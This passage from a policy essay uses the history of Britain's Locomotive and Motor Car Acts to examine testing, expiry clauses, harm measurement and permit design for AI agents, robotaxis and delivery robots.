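| 100,000 tasks | About 10 percent | 140 |
| 10 million tasks | About 0.1 percent | 1 or 2 |

The test is much better than withdrawal for the common fault, because withdrawal comes after 14,000 people have suffered harm. The test would probably miss the fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, so the regulator needs complaints from the public and the power to act on them. Both methods might miss the third fault for months, which may be tolerable if the fault causes a duplicate order but not if it can kill someone.

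Testing makes more sense for agents than for drivers in one respect, because a test of one agent applies to every identical copy. An examiner in 1935 had to test each learner separately, which took half an hour. But a company can change an agent the day after it passes. A certificate should therefore apply to a particular version with particular powers, and the company should have to repeat the relevant tests when it changes either.

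Withdrawal can also be partial. The 1930 Act allowed a court to ban a driver from one class of vehicle, and a regulator could similarly stop an agent from making payments but let it keep searching for goods. The company could regain permission for payments after it fixed the fault and passed a new test. A banned company might try to release the same agent under another name. The 1903 Act dealt with a similar trick by making it an offence to apply for a new licence without disclosing earlier endorsements. A regulator could similarly record an agent's violations against the company and its owners as well as against the agent.

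## Measuring whether a rule prevents harm or delays adoption

The Locomotive Acts' low speed limits and requirement that someone walk ahead of the vehicle may have both prevented accidents and delayed the motor car, because a rule that keeps machines off the road prevents the accidents they would have had there. The historical evidence that the rules delayed adoption is incomplete, but much better than the evidence on whether they prevented harm.

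### Road deaths before 1896

Horse traffic was dangerous long before motor vehicles arrived. Harvey's *Traffic Accidents in London in the Later 19th Century* reprints the earliest surviving London police figures, which cover 1865, the year of the Red Flag Act. That year, 140 people died after being run over in the Metropolitan Police district, and 1,707 were injured. The table lists every death under driven or led horses, but it had no other columns, so a death under a traction engine would have been left out or put in the wrong column.

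In Great Britain, 1,508 people died on the roads in 1869, about 6 per 100,000. According to Hansard, London had 147 deaths among 5,784 street casualties in 1891, and a minister told the Commons that light carts, cabs and vans had caused most of the accidents.

Even these counts are hard to compare, because the police usually recorded a death only if the victim had died by the time they wrote their report. In the City of London, which had its own police force, 13 victims died in 1870. The police listed four as killed and nine as injured, with a footnote saying that the nine later died in hospital.

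The evidence for road engines consists only of individual cases. In 1869 the naturalist Mary Ward fell from her cousins' steam carriage in Ireland and was killed under its wheels. She was a passenger, so a flag would not have protected her. In July 1883 horses pulling an excursion party in north Derbyshire took fright at a traction engine. Lord Edward Cavendish told the Commons that such accidents were frequent, according to Hansard, but gave no number. The law still required the crew to send someone ahead, and if they did, it did not stop the horses from taking fright.

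A death count for traction engines would still not show how dangerous they were, because nobody recorded how far they travelled. Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* cites an estimate of perhaps 8,000 engines working with threshing machines in the 1890s. If these engines killed ten people a year and each travelled 500 miles a year by road, the rate would be 2.5 deaths per million miles. If each travelled only 100 miles and spent the rest of its time in farmyards, the same ten deaths would give a rate of 12.5.

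The figures for horse traffic have a similar gap. Harvey cites an estimate of 370,000 private carriages in 1870 but finds no statistics for commercial vehicles, which caused many of the accidents. Dividing all road deaths by the number of private carriages would therefore greatly exaggerate how dangerous carriages were.

Parliament also missed two chances to test its rules. From 1862 to 1865 the Home Secretary banned engines during the day in some districts but not others, and Agnew has mapped the orders. After 1878 some counties kept the red flag through byelaws while others dropped it. If police had counted engine accidents, they could have compared the two groups of counties.

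### Road deaths after 1896

In August 1896, Bridget Driscoll became the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a petrol car in Britain. Her death is not evidence about the change in the law, because it happened in the grounds of the Crystal Palace in London, where a company was giving rides, and before the new Act took effect in November.

White's *Early road accident investigation* explains that national accident figures by type of vehicle began only in 1909. Light cars had stopped needing a person walking ahead of them thirteen years earlier, so there is no baseline from before the reform. London's figures for 1911 are a rough substitute. Papers Past's *Road Dangers*, a newspaper report of the time, says vehicles killed 410 people there that year. Horse-drawn vehicles killed 122, electric trams 26, and motor buses, cabs and cars 262.

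Horse traffic killed nearly as many people in 1911 as all traffic had in 1891, and motor vehicles killed another 262. Greater London's population grew by less than a third over that period, which explains only a small part of the increase in traffic deaths. The 1891 total may leave out some people who died in hospital, but it would have to leave out a great many to account for the rest.

Motor accidents were also more often fatal. About 2 percent of horse cart accidents killed someone (120 deaths against 5,290 non-fatal accidents), compared with about 5 percent of motor bus accidents (107 deaths against 1,947 non-fatal accidents). The buses' greater weight and speed probably explain much of the difference.

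The trend continued the next year, when London had 538 fatal accidents and street accidents in the United Kingdom rose 10 percent to 38,597. The Gisborne Times' *Street Accidents* (1913) attributes the growing danger to cars and reports that accidents with horse-drawn vehicles were falling.

Walsh mistakenly describes the 134,000 injuries of 1926 as serious. The official figure in Hansard, 133,888 people injured, includes every injury known to the police, however slight. His ratio of injuries to vehicles is otherwise correct. The number of deaths is more reliable, since a death is harder to overlook or misjudge. Police knew of 4,886 deaths that year, or about 11 per 100,000 people, nearly twice the national rate of 1869.

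The motor age therefore made British roads deadlier per person. Keeping cars at walking pace would have prevented many of these deaths, but mainly by preventing most of the driving. These figures don't show whether having someone walk ahead of a vehicle made each mile of travel safer.

### Delay before the petrol car, 1865 to 1885

The first twenty years of the three-decade delay Lindsey describes could have affected only steam vehicles or the work of inventors who might have produced something better than steam.

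Several British engineers were building light steam carriages when Parliament began to legislate. Thomas Rickett built one in 1860, and the Tangye brothers of Birmingham built one in 1862 that could reach about 20 mph. Richard Tangye later wrote that they had prepared to make more and that the 4 mph limit ended the trade. Only a few builders tried again in the following decade. Tangye had an interest in blaming Parliament, but his account is plausible because the limit was about a fifth of the carriage's top speed.

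Parliament's earlier Act had encouraged investment. Nicholson reports that in August 1861 a new company offered £30,000 of shares to market a traction engine, and its prospectus cited the new equality of tolls. But the promoters behind the Act gained least from it, since legal permission did not guarantee them a profitable business.

France is a useful comparison because it had no national flag law. Amédée Bollée, a bell founder in Le Mans, built a twelve-seat steam carriage in 1873 and drove it to Paris two years later. He built more, but they did not lead to a large industry, partly because, according to Foreman-Peck, early steam carriages burned coal and were heavy and hard to steer. Light steam cars became practical at the end of the century, when builders adopted liquid fuel and a boiler that turned water into steam almost at once.

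Foreman-Peck argues that the British restrictions markedly reduced the incentive to invent until 1896, since few entrepreneurs will develop a product for a market that the law has nearly closed. That is probably right, but nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The French experience suggests that without the Acts, Britain would have had more steam carriages before 1885 but not a mass market for them.

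### Delay after the petrol car, 1885 to 1896

The case that the British rule delayed adoption is much stronger for the years after petrol cars went on sale abroad. *An American and European Technological Difference* (Foreman-Peck, 2019) reports that in 1893 the French maker Émile Levassor sold cars to six doctors, five travelling salesmen and three insurance agents. These customers wanted to visit more people in a day. A British doctor who bought the same car would have had to drive it behind a man on foot.

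The Englishman Edward Butler designed a petrol tricycle in the mid-1880s and had a working version by about 1888. In 1890 he wrote that he had abandoned it because the authorities did not allow it on the roads. The early machine was also unreliable, and he lacked the money to manufacture it. The law may have been only one of his difficulties, but it gave investors a good reason not to fund him.

The penalties for breaking the law were fairly modest. Motor Sport lists the fines and costs that Mr Arnold paid in 1896, which add up to £4 6s. That was several weeks' wages for many workers but a small part of the price of a car. Manufacturers were deterred more by the risk that every customer could be prosecuted again the next day.

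*The growth of motor traffic* (1963), part of the government's Buchanan Report on traffic in towns, dates the first car on British roads to 1888 and concludes that the Acts kept cars from taking root "for a few years". It also says Parliament passed the Acts to protect the railways, but the debates of 1865 do not support this. The estimate of the delay is more convincing. French firms began selling petrol cars in some numbers around 1891. Britain's first motor manufacturing group registered in November 1895, after ministers had proposed changing the law, and the Daimler Motor Company followed two months later. These dates fit a delay of about five years.

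### Car output from 1900 to 1914

If the Acts had done lasting damage, Britain should have stayed behind countries that never had them. Output figures are incomplete before 1913, and no reliable British total exists for 1900.

| Year | Britain | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | No reliable total | About 5,800 | Benz alone made 600 | 4,192 |
| 1904 | No reliable total | About 16,900 | No reliable total | 21,692 |
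| 1913 | 34,000 | 45,000 | 23,000 | About 400,000 |
| 1913, per million people | About 750 | About 1,100 | About 340 | About 4,100 |

The figures for 1900 and 1904 come from Foreman-Peck's two papers, and those for 1913 come from Grace's Guide's *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures*. In 1913, seventeen years after the reform, Britain made about three quarters as many vehicles as France and more than Germany, where Benz and Daimler had invented the petrol car.

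Germany had restrictions too, so it is an imperfect example of an unrestricted country. Its officials thought the railways were good enough and discouraged road vehicles. Steam vehicles had to pass expensive annual safety checks, and the city of Mainz refused to let a large company run motor cabs. In 1900 Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles. Benz could still grow because he sold abroad, especially in France. A restrictive country can therefore lose local use of a machine but keep the industry, if its makers can export. British makers before 1896 could also have exported, but they would have had nowhere nearby to test a car at speed.

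The number of new firms suggests that British makers caught up quickly once they could. Foreman-Peck counts 334 makers entering the British industry between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France and 94 in Germany. The number of new British petrol-car makers peaked in 1901, as it did in France and Germany. Many of these firms made very few cars, so the count measures how willing people were to start a business rather than how well the businesses did.

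The 1896 law may still have slowed British engineers. In French races, the average speed of cars that finished rose from about 12 mph in 1895 to 31 mph in March 1900, while the British limit was 12 mph. French engineers could learn on public roads which parts failed at 30 mph, but British engineers could do so legally only on a private track.

Historians of the industry also give causes that have little to do with road law. Foreman-Peck writes that patents held back British makers after safety legislation had done so, and left much of the market to French imports. The promoter Harry Lawson had bought up patents and tried to charge other makers for using them. Veteran Car Run's *An interesting read unsound finance* reports that John Scott-Montagu, the MP who later promoted number plates, told the Automobile Club in 1900 that Lawson's patents were almost worthless. Scott-Montagu blamed unsound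 finance and company boards with no practical motorists.

The economic historian S. B. Saul, in a 1962 article on the industry before 1914, put more weight on how British firms worked, arguing that their engineers focused on individual designs and technical quality and gave too little attention to production methods and the market. Thoms and Donelly, in *The Coventry Motor Car Industry*, likewise find that in 1914 routine factory work had not yet replaced craft skills in car making. Ford's British results support Saul. Ford, which worked under the same road laws as its rivals, built 6,139 cars in Britain from American kits in 1913, about 18 percent of national output and twice as many as Wolseley, a leading British maker.

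The American lead in car ownership also mostly opened after 1910, so a British law that ended in 1896 is a poor explanation for it. In 1910 Great Britain had an estimated 145,000 motor vehicles, according to Hansard (1939), and the United States had 458,500 registered cars, according to Clemson University's *The Automobile*. That is 3.6 vehicles per thousand people in Britain and 5 in America, although the British count includes motorcycles. Ford had introduced the Model T in 1908, and American car sales nearly doubled from 181,000 in 1910 to 356,000 in 1912, according to Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*.

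In 1914 Britain had 132,000 private cars, 124,000 motorcycles and 51,000 commercial vehicles, according to Grace's Guide's *1914 Automotive Facts and Figures*, so its motorists were not short of cars by then either. The Acts probably delayed early car use in Britain by about five years and deprived the country of a chance to lead the industry in the 1890s, but most of the British industry's later weakness had other causes.

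### Bans in Graubünden and Prince Edward Island

Two small places went further than Britain and banned cars altogether. The Swiss canton of Graubünden closed its roads to them in August 1900. Motorists crossing the canton had to hire horses to pull their cars. Its citizens voted on the ban about ten times and usually kept it, until about 52 percent voted to end it in June 1925.

Prince Edward Island, a farming province in eastern Canada, banned cars in 1908, when it had about seven. Offenders risked a $500 fine or six months in prison. In 1913 the province began to allow cars on some roads three days a week, so that people with nervous horses could travel on the other days. It lifted the remaining restrictions by 1919.

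The length of the delay is clearer in Graubünden than in Britain, since almost nobody there could drive legally. The bans must also have prevented nearly all local car accidents. But neither place has good accident figures from before and after its restrictions, so the number of lives saved is unknown. It is also unclear how much the residents lost. Graubünden had an extensive narrow-gauge railway that carried tourists and goods, so a car was less useful there than in a region without trains.

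A place that bans a machine gets no evidence from its own roads, but it can use evidence from its neighbours. If every place had waited for its neighbours to try cars first, there would have been no such evidence. By 1925 Graubünden's voters had twenty-five years of it from other Swiss cantons, and nearly half still wanted the ban. This suggests that many disliked cars on mountain roads rather than doubted the facts about them. Prince Edward Island's three-day rule gave local people some direct experience of cars at a lower risk.

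### A formula for temporary restrictions

A drafter can compare harm and delay by putting both into money for one year:

net value = (yearly harm × share prevented) + value of what is learned − (yearly benefit × share of use lost)

The yearly harm and benefit are those that would occur without the rule. The rule is worth having if the result is positive. If the machine replaces something more dangerous, such as a tired human driver, the accidents it avoids count as part of the benefit. American transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million, so deaths and lost time can be included in the same calculation.

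The value of learning is the money that better information saves when the legislature later chooses a permanent rule. For example, if choosing the wrong permanent rule would cost $5 million, and a year of good records makes the right choice 10 percentage points more likely, the records are worth $500,000.

A hypothetical city is considering whether to require an escort for every delivery robot for one year. It expects escorts to prevent 60 percent of the harm but make 40 percent of deliveries too expensive. Unrestricted deliveries would be worth $5 million a year to residents and shops. The city does not know how much harm the robots would do, so it tries two figures.

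| | High harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm without the rule | $4 million | $1 million |
| Harm prevented (60 percent) | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Value of what is learned | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Benefit lost (40 percent of $5 million) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net value | +$0.9 million | −$0.9 million |

The escort rule is a good idea in one case and a bad one in the other, though the cases differ only in the amount of harm. The rule breaks even when yearly harm is $2.5 million, or $2.50 per delivery if the robots would make a million deliveries a year. The city only needs to know whether the harm is above or below this figure, and it might learn that from a modest trial.

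A rule's net value also depends on how widely the robots are used. Suppose that in the low-harm case the robots are still rare, so that harm and benefit are both a quarter as large. The rule now prevents $150,000 of harm and costs $500,000 in lost deliveries. If the records are still worth $500,000, the net value is +$150,000. The same rule can therefore be worthwhile in the first year and wasteful once the robots are common, because the cost of delay grows with use while the value of the records does not.

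Officials learned little from the Locomotive Acts because they kept no count of engines, miles or accidents. After 1885 the Acts also stopped nearly all normal use of cars, so there was little experience to record. A restriction that produces no data can be justified only by the harm it prevents.

The formula leaves out who gains and who loses. In 1865, horse riders bore much of the risk from engines, while engine owners and their customers got most of the benefit. A legislature may reasonably protect bystanders even when the formula's total is slightly negative, but it should know how much benefit it is giving up to do so.

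### Waymo's crash rate

Harm is easier to estimate for driverless taxis than for other AI agents. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method in 2025, when the fleet had covered 56.7 million miles. They counted every Waymo crash with a reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. They calculated the rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. They raised the human rate because many drivers never report minor crashes, and they gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This is a much better comparison than a national average, which would mix San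 Francisco with rural highways.

Critics can still object to the benchmark because Waymo chose it and did the analysis, and because the correction for unreported crashes is an estimate. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Finally, Waymo's cars travel some miles empty on the way to a passenger. A crash on those trips can't injure anyone inside the taxi, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person aboard.

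If these objections meant that the human benchmark was twice as high as it should be, the 82 percent reduction would become 64 percent. The benchmark would have to be more than five times its correct value for the advantage to disappear. The objections are good reasons to doubt the exact number, but they are unlikely to reverse the result.

A lower rate of minor crashes does not prove a lower rate of deaths, as Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned. At one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would be involved in crashes causing between three and four deaths over 270 million miles. If Waymo had one or two, the difference could easily be luck. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 percent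 confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven roughly that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in San Francisco in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. Waymo will therefore need many more miles to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

An injury rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin injured no one on those occasions, so the company's injury count does not include those violations. A regulator needs reports of such violations as well as the crash rate.

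Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, so outsiders can check some of this work. Since 2021, US federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but not the miles their cars drive. If a company keeps its mileage private, the public can't calculate its crash rate. Parliament similarly had a count of the harm from horse traffic, but no measure of how much horse traffic there was.

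### Exposure for software agents

Software agents don't travel miles, so their rate of harm has to be measured in another unit, such as tasks completed, individual actions taken or contacts with outsiders. The choice of unit can change which agent looks safer. Suppose two companies report the following for one year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from outsiders | 200 | 50 |
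| Tasks | 2 million | 100,000 |
| Actions | 20 million | 20 million |
| Messages to outsiders | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Complaints per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 5 |
| Complaints per million actions | 10 | 2.5 |
| Complaints per 10,000 messages | 1 | 1 |

Company B looks five times worse per task but four times better per action, because its agents do longer jobs and most of their steps, such as opening a web page, affect nobody else. The two companies are equal per message sent to an outsider. Harm per message is the best measure for deception or abuse, because the number of pages an agent reads first does not change how a message affects its recipient. For financial harm, the number of payments or the amount spent would be a better basis for comparison.

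No single organisation holds all of these figures:

- **The developer** of the model knows how many requests it processed, but often not what the customer's agent did with the answers.
- **The deployer** usually has the most complete record, including tasks, messages and purchases.
- **Payment companies** know how many purchases took place and how many customers disputed, but can separate agents from people only if the payment carries a mark.
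- **Websites and email providers** see agents from many companies, but may mistake them for ordinary users.

An agent running on a private computer may leave no record with a developer or deployer. Estimates for such agents would have to come from the sites they visit.

Payments are the most promising place to start. Card networks already divide disputed payments by total payments to find shops with too many disputes. If agents marked their purchases, the networks could calculate a dispute rate for agents and compare it with the rate for people buying the same kinds of goods. Messages have no such benchmark yet. Online marketplaces could produce one from the complaints they receive about human buyers and sellers, though many people who deal with an agent will not know to report it as an agent.

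Public databases of AI incidents cannot fill this gap. They collect news stories and reports, which help identify new kinds of harm, but the number of entries also rises when agents become more common or journalists take more interest in them. Cavendish's claim of "frequent" accidents in 1883 had the same weakness.

A legislature could ask each deployer for a few quarterly totals, such as messages to outsiders, payments, new accounts and complaints, without requiring it to disclose the contents of messages or who bought what. An auditor could compare the payments a company reported with those a card network processed, to catch any company that overstated its activity to make its rate of harm look lower. The reports should begin some months before any restriction, to provide a baseline. British officials started counting accidents by type of vehicle too late to learn what the reform of 1896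 had changed.

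## Writing the expiry, renewal and repeal of a rule

Records of harm are useful only if lawmakers have to review them and make a decision. Parliament gave both the Red Flag Act and the Motor Car Act 1903 an end date, which should have forced a decision, but it then kept renewing them for decades.

### How two temporary Acts became permanent

The 1865 Act was originally due to expire in September 1867, according to modern lists of British statutes. Parliament extended it through the Expiring Laws Continuance Acts, each of which renewed many temporary laws at once, usually for a year. In 1871 Earl Grey hoped the Lords would refuse to renew it, but they did not. Hansard's *Locomotives on Roads Bill* lists new bills in 1872, 1873 and 1874, but Colonel Chaplin told the Commons in 1877 that Parliament had passed no law on the subject since 1865, according to Hansard's *Locomotives On Common Roads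 Bill*. The 1878 reform removed the flag requirement but left the rest of the Act temporary, and MPs were still renewing it in 1912.

The 1903 Act was to last until 31 December 1906 "and no longer, unless Parliament shall otherwise determine". Captain Craig read these words to the Commons in 1912 and said that Parliament used them to keep control over such laws (Hansard, 1912).

At first the expiry date had some effect. In May 1905 an MP asked about the speed of cars in London, and the Home Secretary reminded him that the Act was temporary and would come before Parliament for "renewal or review" the next session (Hansard, 1905). The government appointed the Royal Commission that year to advise on what should follow the Act. The Commission reported in July 1906, five months before the deadline.

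The review was on time, but no decision followed. Hansard's *Motor Car Legislation* records that John Burns, the minister responsible, could not promise a new law and proposed to renew the old one for another year. In May 1908 an MP asked for new legislation because of the number of fatal accidents, and Burns again declined to promise any (Hansard, 1908). Two months later another MP asked whether the House could discuss the Motor Car Act's inclusion in that year's renewal bill. H. H. Asquith, the prime minister, replied that he understood the rules did not allow MPs to discuss the merits of particular Acts in the bill (Hansard, 1908).

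In 1922 a select committee under Major-General Seely examined the whole system and recommended making an experimental Act permanent if Parliament had renewed it every year without opposition and it was not obsolete. The government's bill therefore listed both the 1865 Act and the 1903 Motor Car Act to be made permanent. Viscount Curzon, a keen motorist, objected that ministers themselves called the Motor Car Act out of date (Hansard (1922)).

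The junior transport minister at first agreed with Curzon and moved an amendment to keep the Act on yearly renewal, because the government had promised a new motor law. According to Hansard, Seely protested that this would defeat the purpose of his committee, and the minister withdrew it. Yearly renewal therefore seems to have ended in 1922, although some accounts say that it continued until 1930. The promised law came eight years later, when the Act, written to last three years, had been in force for 27.

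The committee's test was flawed because it treated a lack of opposition as a sign that an Act was sound, when the renewal procedure gave opponents very little chance to object.

### Why renewal was easier than a decision

The renewal bill of 1912 covered 36 Acts, including the Ballot Act and a law to protect the sand grouse. MPs could propose to strike an Act from the list, but they could not amend it. The chairman ruled, citing a precedent from 1854, that they could not use the bill to make an Act permanent. Seely's committee added that governments always introduced the bill very late in the session, when there was little time to discuss it. It concluded that yearly renewal, which was meant to protect the rights of MPs, was "liable to become a menace" to them.

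Under this procedure, striking out the 1903 Act would have ended the 20 mph limit, but for most of this period it would also have ended number plates and driving licences. An MP who disliked only the speed limit therefore had good reason to vote to keep the whole Act.

Ministers had little reason to change the system, because renewing all 36 Acts took a few hours of debate, while a new motor law could have taken weeks and was sure to anger somebody. In 1912 Charles Masterman, a Treasury minister, conceded that the system was unsatisfactory and said the only difficulty was finding parliamentary time (Hansard, 1912). Watson Rutherford was protesting against the renewal bill for the eighth time. A few days later MPs voted 214 to 113 against a proposal to renew the Acts for only six months. Its proposer had hoped the shorter term would force a full debate.

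The motor interest and its critics also disagreed about what should replace the old Act. Some MPs wanted to abolish the speed limit, while others wanted tighter rules because of road deaths, so each side could prefer the old Act to the other's preferred replacement. There is less direct evidence for this explanation than for the shortage of time, but a 1927 draft of a new law supports it. According to Commercial Motor, the draft still contained alternative clauses on speed, one of which would have exempted most private cars.

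Parliament had a register of its temporary laws, so forgetting them was not the problem. It printed the register following a select committee of 1866 and was still doing so in 1908, according to Hansard (1908).

Parliament changed the motor laws during these years through separate Acts. Rutherford counted six sets of amendments to the 1865 Act. The *Roads Act, 1920* (Irish Statute Book, 1920) repealed the registration section of the 1903 Act when it set up a new system, and left other sections on yearly renewal.

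A law may be revived even after it expires. The new Irish Free State's *Expiring Laws Continuance Act, 1922* (Irish Statute Book, 1922), passed on 21 December, renewed the 1865 and 1903 Acts ten days before they would have ended there. It also revived two local government laws that had expired in August and validated what officials had done under them since. Ireland kept the Motor Car Act until 1933.

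### The repeal campaign of 1895 and 1896

A public campaign, much more than the yearly renewal votes, freed light cars from the Locomotive Acts. The campaign's most respectable figure was Sir David Salomons, an engineer and the mayor of Tunbridge Wells, who organised Britain's first exhibition of motor vehicles in October 1895. The showground was too soft to drive on, so he led the cars onto the public road. According to a later account, not one horse "so much as lifted an eye". A few horses on one afternoon were weak evidence, but Salomons had answered the main fear of 1865, that the vehicles would frighten horses, in front of a crowd.

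Evelyn Ellis, another enthusiast, had brought a French car to England that summer. He drove it around the country and tried to get prosecuted, but the authorities left him alone. Salomons also led the Self-Propelled Traffic Association, founded in 1895, and spent many hours advising officials on what a new law should contain.

Harry Lawson, the promoter who had bought up motor patents, had more money at stake. He was selling shares in motor companies, and those shares would be worth little if customers could not use their cars. In February 1896 Ellis gave the Prince of Wales a ride in London, and Lawson held a promotional event for almost 1,700 people the next day. The campaigners could also point to France, which already had a motor industry. Henry Sturmey started *The Autocar* in November 1895 partly to report on that industry.

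The campaigners had several advantages over the engine owners of the 1870s. Liberal and Conservative governments both introduced bills. Light cars were still so rare that few British businesses felt threatened by them. The bill left the Locomotive Acts in force for heavy engines, so county authorities worried about their roads and bridges had less reason to oppose it. Its drafters listed the laws that would no longer apply to light vehicles, including one section of the Thames Embankment Act 1862 (Hansard).

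The Commons amended the bill to tax light locomotives. Lord Glenesk called the tax a deterrent and blamed it on a desire to hold back the new enterprise. According to Hansard, he dropped his objection because he doubted that the Lords could amend a tax and did not want to endanger the bill.

Exempting a class of vehicles was quicker than rewriting the law, but it made it hard to tell which of the old rules still applied. Rutherford complained in 1912 that an Act on Irish highways had incidentally repealed a section of the 1865 Act. Four years later, a writer in Commercial Motor told owners of heavy engines that they continually had to check whether a section was still in force. Vermont avoided this problem by repealing its law after two years.

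A drafter can use an exemption to free a safe class of machines quickly, but should also set a date for rewriting the rules that remain. Otherwise the people who won the exemption lose interest in changing the law, and the users still bound by it may be too few to get it changed.

### What scholars say about expiry clauses

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws are most useful when lawmakers know little about a problem and expect to learn more. An end date lets them act early and correct the law later. It can also make a law easier to pass, because opponents are more willing to accept a burden that may end. The drawback is that lawmakers have to pass the law again to keep it.

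Rebecca Kysar was more critical in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). She studied temporary provisions in American tax law, many of which Congress renewed repeatedly. Each deadline gave lobbyists a reason to return and politicians another chance to collect their support. Businesses also found it harder to plan. An AI company with a popular product and a large lobbying budget could gain from the same process, while pedestrians would have to organise again at every renewal.

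Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) distinguishes sunset (expiry) clauses from experimental legislation, which applies a rule to a limited group or area for a limited time so that lawmakers can evaluate the results before extending it. The Motor Car Act had a sunset clause but was not experimental, since it applied everywhere at once. Oxford's trial of the 30 mph limit in 1933 was closer to an experiment.

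American states have the longest experience with regular expiry. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which agencies closed unless the legislature renewed them. Most states copied it within a few years, but several later suspended or repealed their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, in which a permanent staff reviews each agency about every twelve years, on a staggered schedule, and publishes recommendations before the legislature votes. The state has abolished or merged dozens of agencies as a result.

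An expiry date can also force a change in a single controversial rule. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, became the legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress renewed it several times. By the June 2015 deadline, the public knew about the programme, and supporters did not have the votes to renew the section unchanged. The section lapsed briefly before Congress restored it in a form that ended bulk collection.

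Unlike the British renewals, the 2015 vote covered a few named powers, which Congress could amend and the country could briefly manage without. Lawmakers will renew a law regardless of the evidence if letting it lapse would cause chaos.

### Expiry, review and delay in AI law

Utah's 2024 AI law, which set up an office to study AI, was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and, in the same session, narrowed the duty to disclose the use of AI. One year was too short to learn much about harm, but long enough to find out which duties businesses thought unclear or excessive. The extension passed as a bill on AI, so legislators could amend the law as they renewed it.

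The European Union's AI Act has no general expiry date. The European Commission must check every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and must evaluate the whole Act every four years. The Commission's power to adjust parts of the Act lasts five years and renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. This makes renewal even easier than in the British system, because it doesn't require a vote.

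California's S.B. 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of an advanced model and a large developer. A similar annual review could have identified the problem with the steam tricycle in 1881, although legislators would still have had to act on the advice.

Several governments have postponed AI rules before they took effect. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case the standards were never finished. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and moved the start to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Colorado's legislators could not agree in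 August 2025 on how to amend their AI law, so they moved its start from February to June 2026.

Postponing a rule is reasonable if companies cannot yet comply with it. But a rule that has not started produces no evidence about whether it works, and companies that prepared on time have paid for nothing. Lawmakers could start the reporting duties on the original date and postpone only the duties that depend on missing standards. They would have some data when the rest of the rule began.

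A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets a company try a product under supervision for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. Utah's AI office can make such agreements for 12 months and extend them once. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox. A company in one of these sandboxes that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. Outside the sandboxes, companies can test some high-risk systems in real conditions for six months and extend the test once by up to six more.

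Sandbox results can look better than results from ordinary use, because the companies that apply may be more careful than others and they know that an official is watching. A regulator should therefore treat a good result as a reason for a larger trial, and be slower to accept it as proof that a rule is unnecessary.

Britain's trials of rented electric scooters show how a pilot can become a lasting arrangement. They began in July 2020 and were meant to take 12 months. The government published an evaluation in December 2022 but did not pass a permanent law. Instead, as in 1906, ministers chose another extension after the review, and by 2025 they had extended the trials to May 2028. Riding a privately owned scooter on the road remained illegal.

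San Francisco's 2018 scooter pilot was better designed in one respect, because its two companies knew from the start that good conduct could earn them a larger fleet before the pilot ended. Each could run 625 scooters for the first six months, and up to 1,250 after that if the city was satisfied with their performance.

### A model clause for delivery robots

Suppose a city wants to allow delivery robots on its pavements from 1 March 2027. It decides that one injury to a member of the public per 100,000 miles is the most it will accept. The council could adopt this clause:

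1. **Start.** The city may issue permits for up to 50 robots in total, at no more than 4 mph.
2. **Lapse.** All permits end on 28 February 2029. Operators then have 14 days to remove their robots.
3. **Reports.** Each operator reports every month the miles travelled, deliveries made, injuries, complaints, and every occasion on which a robot blocked a pavement for more than two minutes. It reports an injury within 24 hours. The city suspends the permit of an operator that conceals one.
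4. **Loosening.** The limit rises to 150 robots if the fleet covers its first 300,000 miles with no injuries, or its first 480,000 miles with no more than one.
5. **Tightening.** The limit falls to 25 robots and 3 mph if the fleet causes four injuries within 100,000 miles. It stays there until the city publishes its reasons for accepting that the operators have corrected the cause.
6. **Evaluation.** The transport department publishes the data and its recommendation by 30 November 2028.
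7. **Renewal.** The council may renew the permits once, for up to 12 months, after a public hearing. The renewal must be a separate measure that deals with nothing else, and members must be able to amend it.
8. **Lasting duties.** Identification, insurance and the duty to report injuries stand in a separate ordinance with no end date.

The 300,000-mile figure comes from the statistical rule used earlier for payments. If the robots cause no injuries over that distance, the true rate is probably below three in 300,000 miles, or one in 100,000 miles. Allowing one injury raises the distance needed for the same confidence to about 480,000 miles.

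The fleet has to be large enough to show whether the robots are safe before the permits lapse. If 50 robots each travel 20 miles a day for 25 days a month, they cover 25,000 miles a month. They reach 300,000 miles after a year and 480,000 after about 19 months, in time for the evaluation. With only nine robots, the number San Francisco allowed in 2017, the first 300,000 miles would take more than five years, and the permits would lapse long before anyone knew whether the robots were safe.

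The thresholds will sometimes give the wrong answer, because injuries are rare and partly a matter of luck. The table assumes that injuries happen independently and that the limit stays at 50 robots until the fleet passes the test for loosening.

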